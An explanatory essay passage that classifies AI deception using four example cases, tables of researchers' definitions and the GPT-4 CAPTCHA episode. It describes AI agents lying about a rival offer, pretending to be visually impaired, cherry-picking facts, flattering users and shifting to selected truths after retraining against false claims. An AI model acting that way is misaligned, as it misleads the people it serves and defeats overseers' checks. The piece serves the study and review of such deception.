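A booking agent is negotiating the hire of a village hall. In its written reasoning, it notes that it has no offer from another hall but that mentioning one would bring the price down. It then tells the owner that £450 is too much because another hall is available for £400, and she lowers her price.

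| Check | Health chatbot | Sales agent | Cold-remedy chatbot | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Are the premises true?** | All but the trial | Yes | Yes, she took it and recovered | No, there is no other offer |
| **Do they support the conclusion?** | Yes, even without the trial | Weakly | Hardly, since colds usually clear up anyway | Yes, if the offer were real |
| **What did it leave out?** | Nothing important | Both breakdowns | That most people recover without treatment | That it had no other offer |
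| **What did it represent or aim at?** | Unknown from one answer | It had the record, and its training rewarded sales | Its training rewarded approval | Its reasoning marked the claim as false and useful |
| **How did the person come to believe it?** | He weighed several reasons, perhaps giving the trial too much weight | She assumed it would have mentioned any breakdowns | She already suspected it and welcomed the agreement | She took its word and reasoned correctly |

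The booking agent has a well-known precedent. When researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its 2023 release, the model got a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by telling him it was a person with a visual impairment. El-Sayed and colleagues count this as misrepresenting its identity. The model had written in its reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

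A model's written reasoning is strong evidence of how it reached an answer, but not a perfect record. A reviewer could check the reasoning by telling the booking agent that the owner has already agreed to £400. If the agent then stops mentioning another hall, it was probably using that claim to lower the price.

### Where the verdict depends on the definition

The table applies the definitions to these outputs.

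| Definition | Health chatbot | Sales agent | Cold-remedy chatbot | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **El-Sayed and colleagues:** manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information | Mixed, since most of its reasons are good | Mixed, since each fact is relevant but the selection misrepresents the car | Yes, if it exploits her bias | Yes |
| **Akbulut and colleagues:** manipulation is deliberate | No, without evidence that it was deliberate | Only if training or behaviour can make it deliberate | No, without further evidence | Yes, judging by its reasoning |
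| **Ward and colleagues:** deception needs functional belief and intent | No, unless tests show both | Yes, if it hides the breakdowns to make the car seem reliable | No, if it treats the inference as good in other settings too | Yes |
| **Park and colleagues:** deception is systematic and serves another outcome | Only if it regularly invents studies to be convincing | Yes, if it does this regularly | Yes, if it does this regularly | Only if the lie is part of a pattern |
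| **Tarsney:** deception leads people away from beliefs they would endorse under better conditions | Yes about the trial, no about the exercise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Klenk:** manipulation is indifferent to revealing reasons | Depends on why it cited the trial | Yes | Yes, if it agreed in order to win approval | Yes |

The definitions agree most about the booking agent, though a strict reading of Park and colleagues would require more than one lie. The definitions disagree most about the cold-remedy chatbot. Nobody may have meant it to mislead, and it may treat its bad inference as good, but its training favoured pleasing people over helping them judge what had happened. If deception requires a deceiver who knows the inference is bad, the chatbot isn't deceptive, but if it only requires a process that systematically produces false beliefs for the sake of something else, training on users'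 approval has made the chatbot deceptive.

A single transcript in which the health chatbot invents a study shouldn't decide how the error is classified, because the classification depends on when the chatbot invents studies. If it does so as often in neutral summaries as in advice, the problem is probably hallucination. If it does so mainly when a user seems unconvinced, the same error looks much worse, because the invented studies seem to be a means of persuasion.

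The sales agent's misleading output is the easiest to overlook because every statement in it would pass a fact-check. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as a way of altering a person's choices and rate that group of methods as an intermediate risk of harm, below deception. But in Rogers and colleagues' land negotiation, selected true statements misled people about as well as an outright lie. When an agent has the whole record but answers a direct question with only one favorable entry, a reviewer has reason to treat that answer as seriously as a false statement.

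Reviewers should therefore record false arguments and deceptive arguments separately. An argument can be false because a premise is untrue or because the inference fails, but neither flaw shows why the system produced it. An argument can also be deceptive without containing anything false. A reviewer can usually identify a false argument from the transcript, but to identify a deceptive one she may need to examine the system's instructions, training and behaviour in other conversations. When she doesn't have that evidence, "unknown" is a better entry than "honest mistake". It also helps to record which definition of deception she used.

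Experimenters also need to distinguish whether an explanation is true from what they asked the model to do. Danry and colleagues mislabelled an item about flight recorders, and could have found the error more easily if they had recorded the two separately.

Counting only false arguments can also reward an AI for switching to other ways of misleading people. Suppose a dealer reviews 1,000 sales conversations and finds that the agent makes a false claim about a car in 60 of them and misleads the buyer with selected truths in another 40. The dealer retrains the agent with a penalty for false claims. In the next 1,000 conversations, the agent makes a false claim in 20 and misleads the buyer with selected truths in another 90. The dealer's count of false claims has fallen by two thirds, but the number of misled buyers has risen from 100 to 110.
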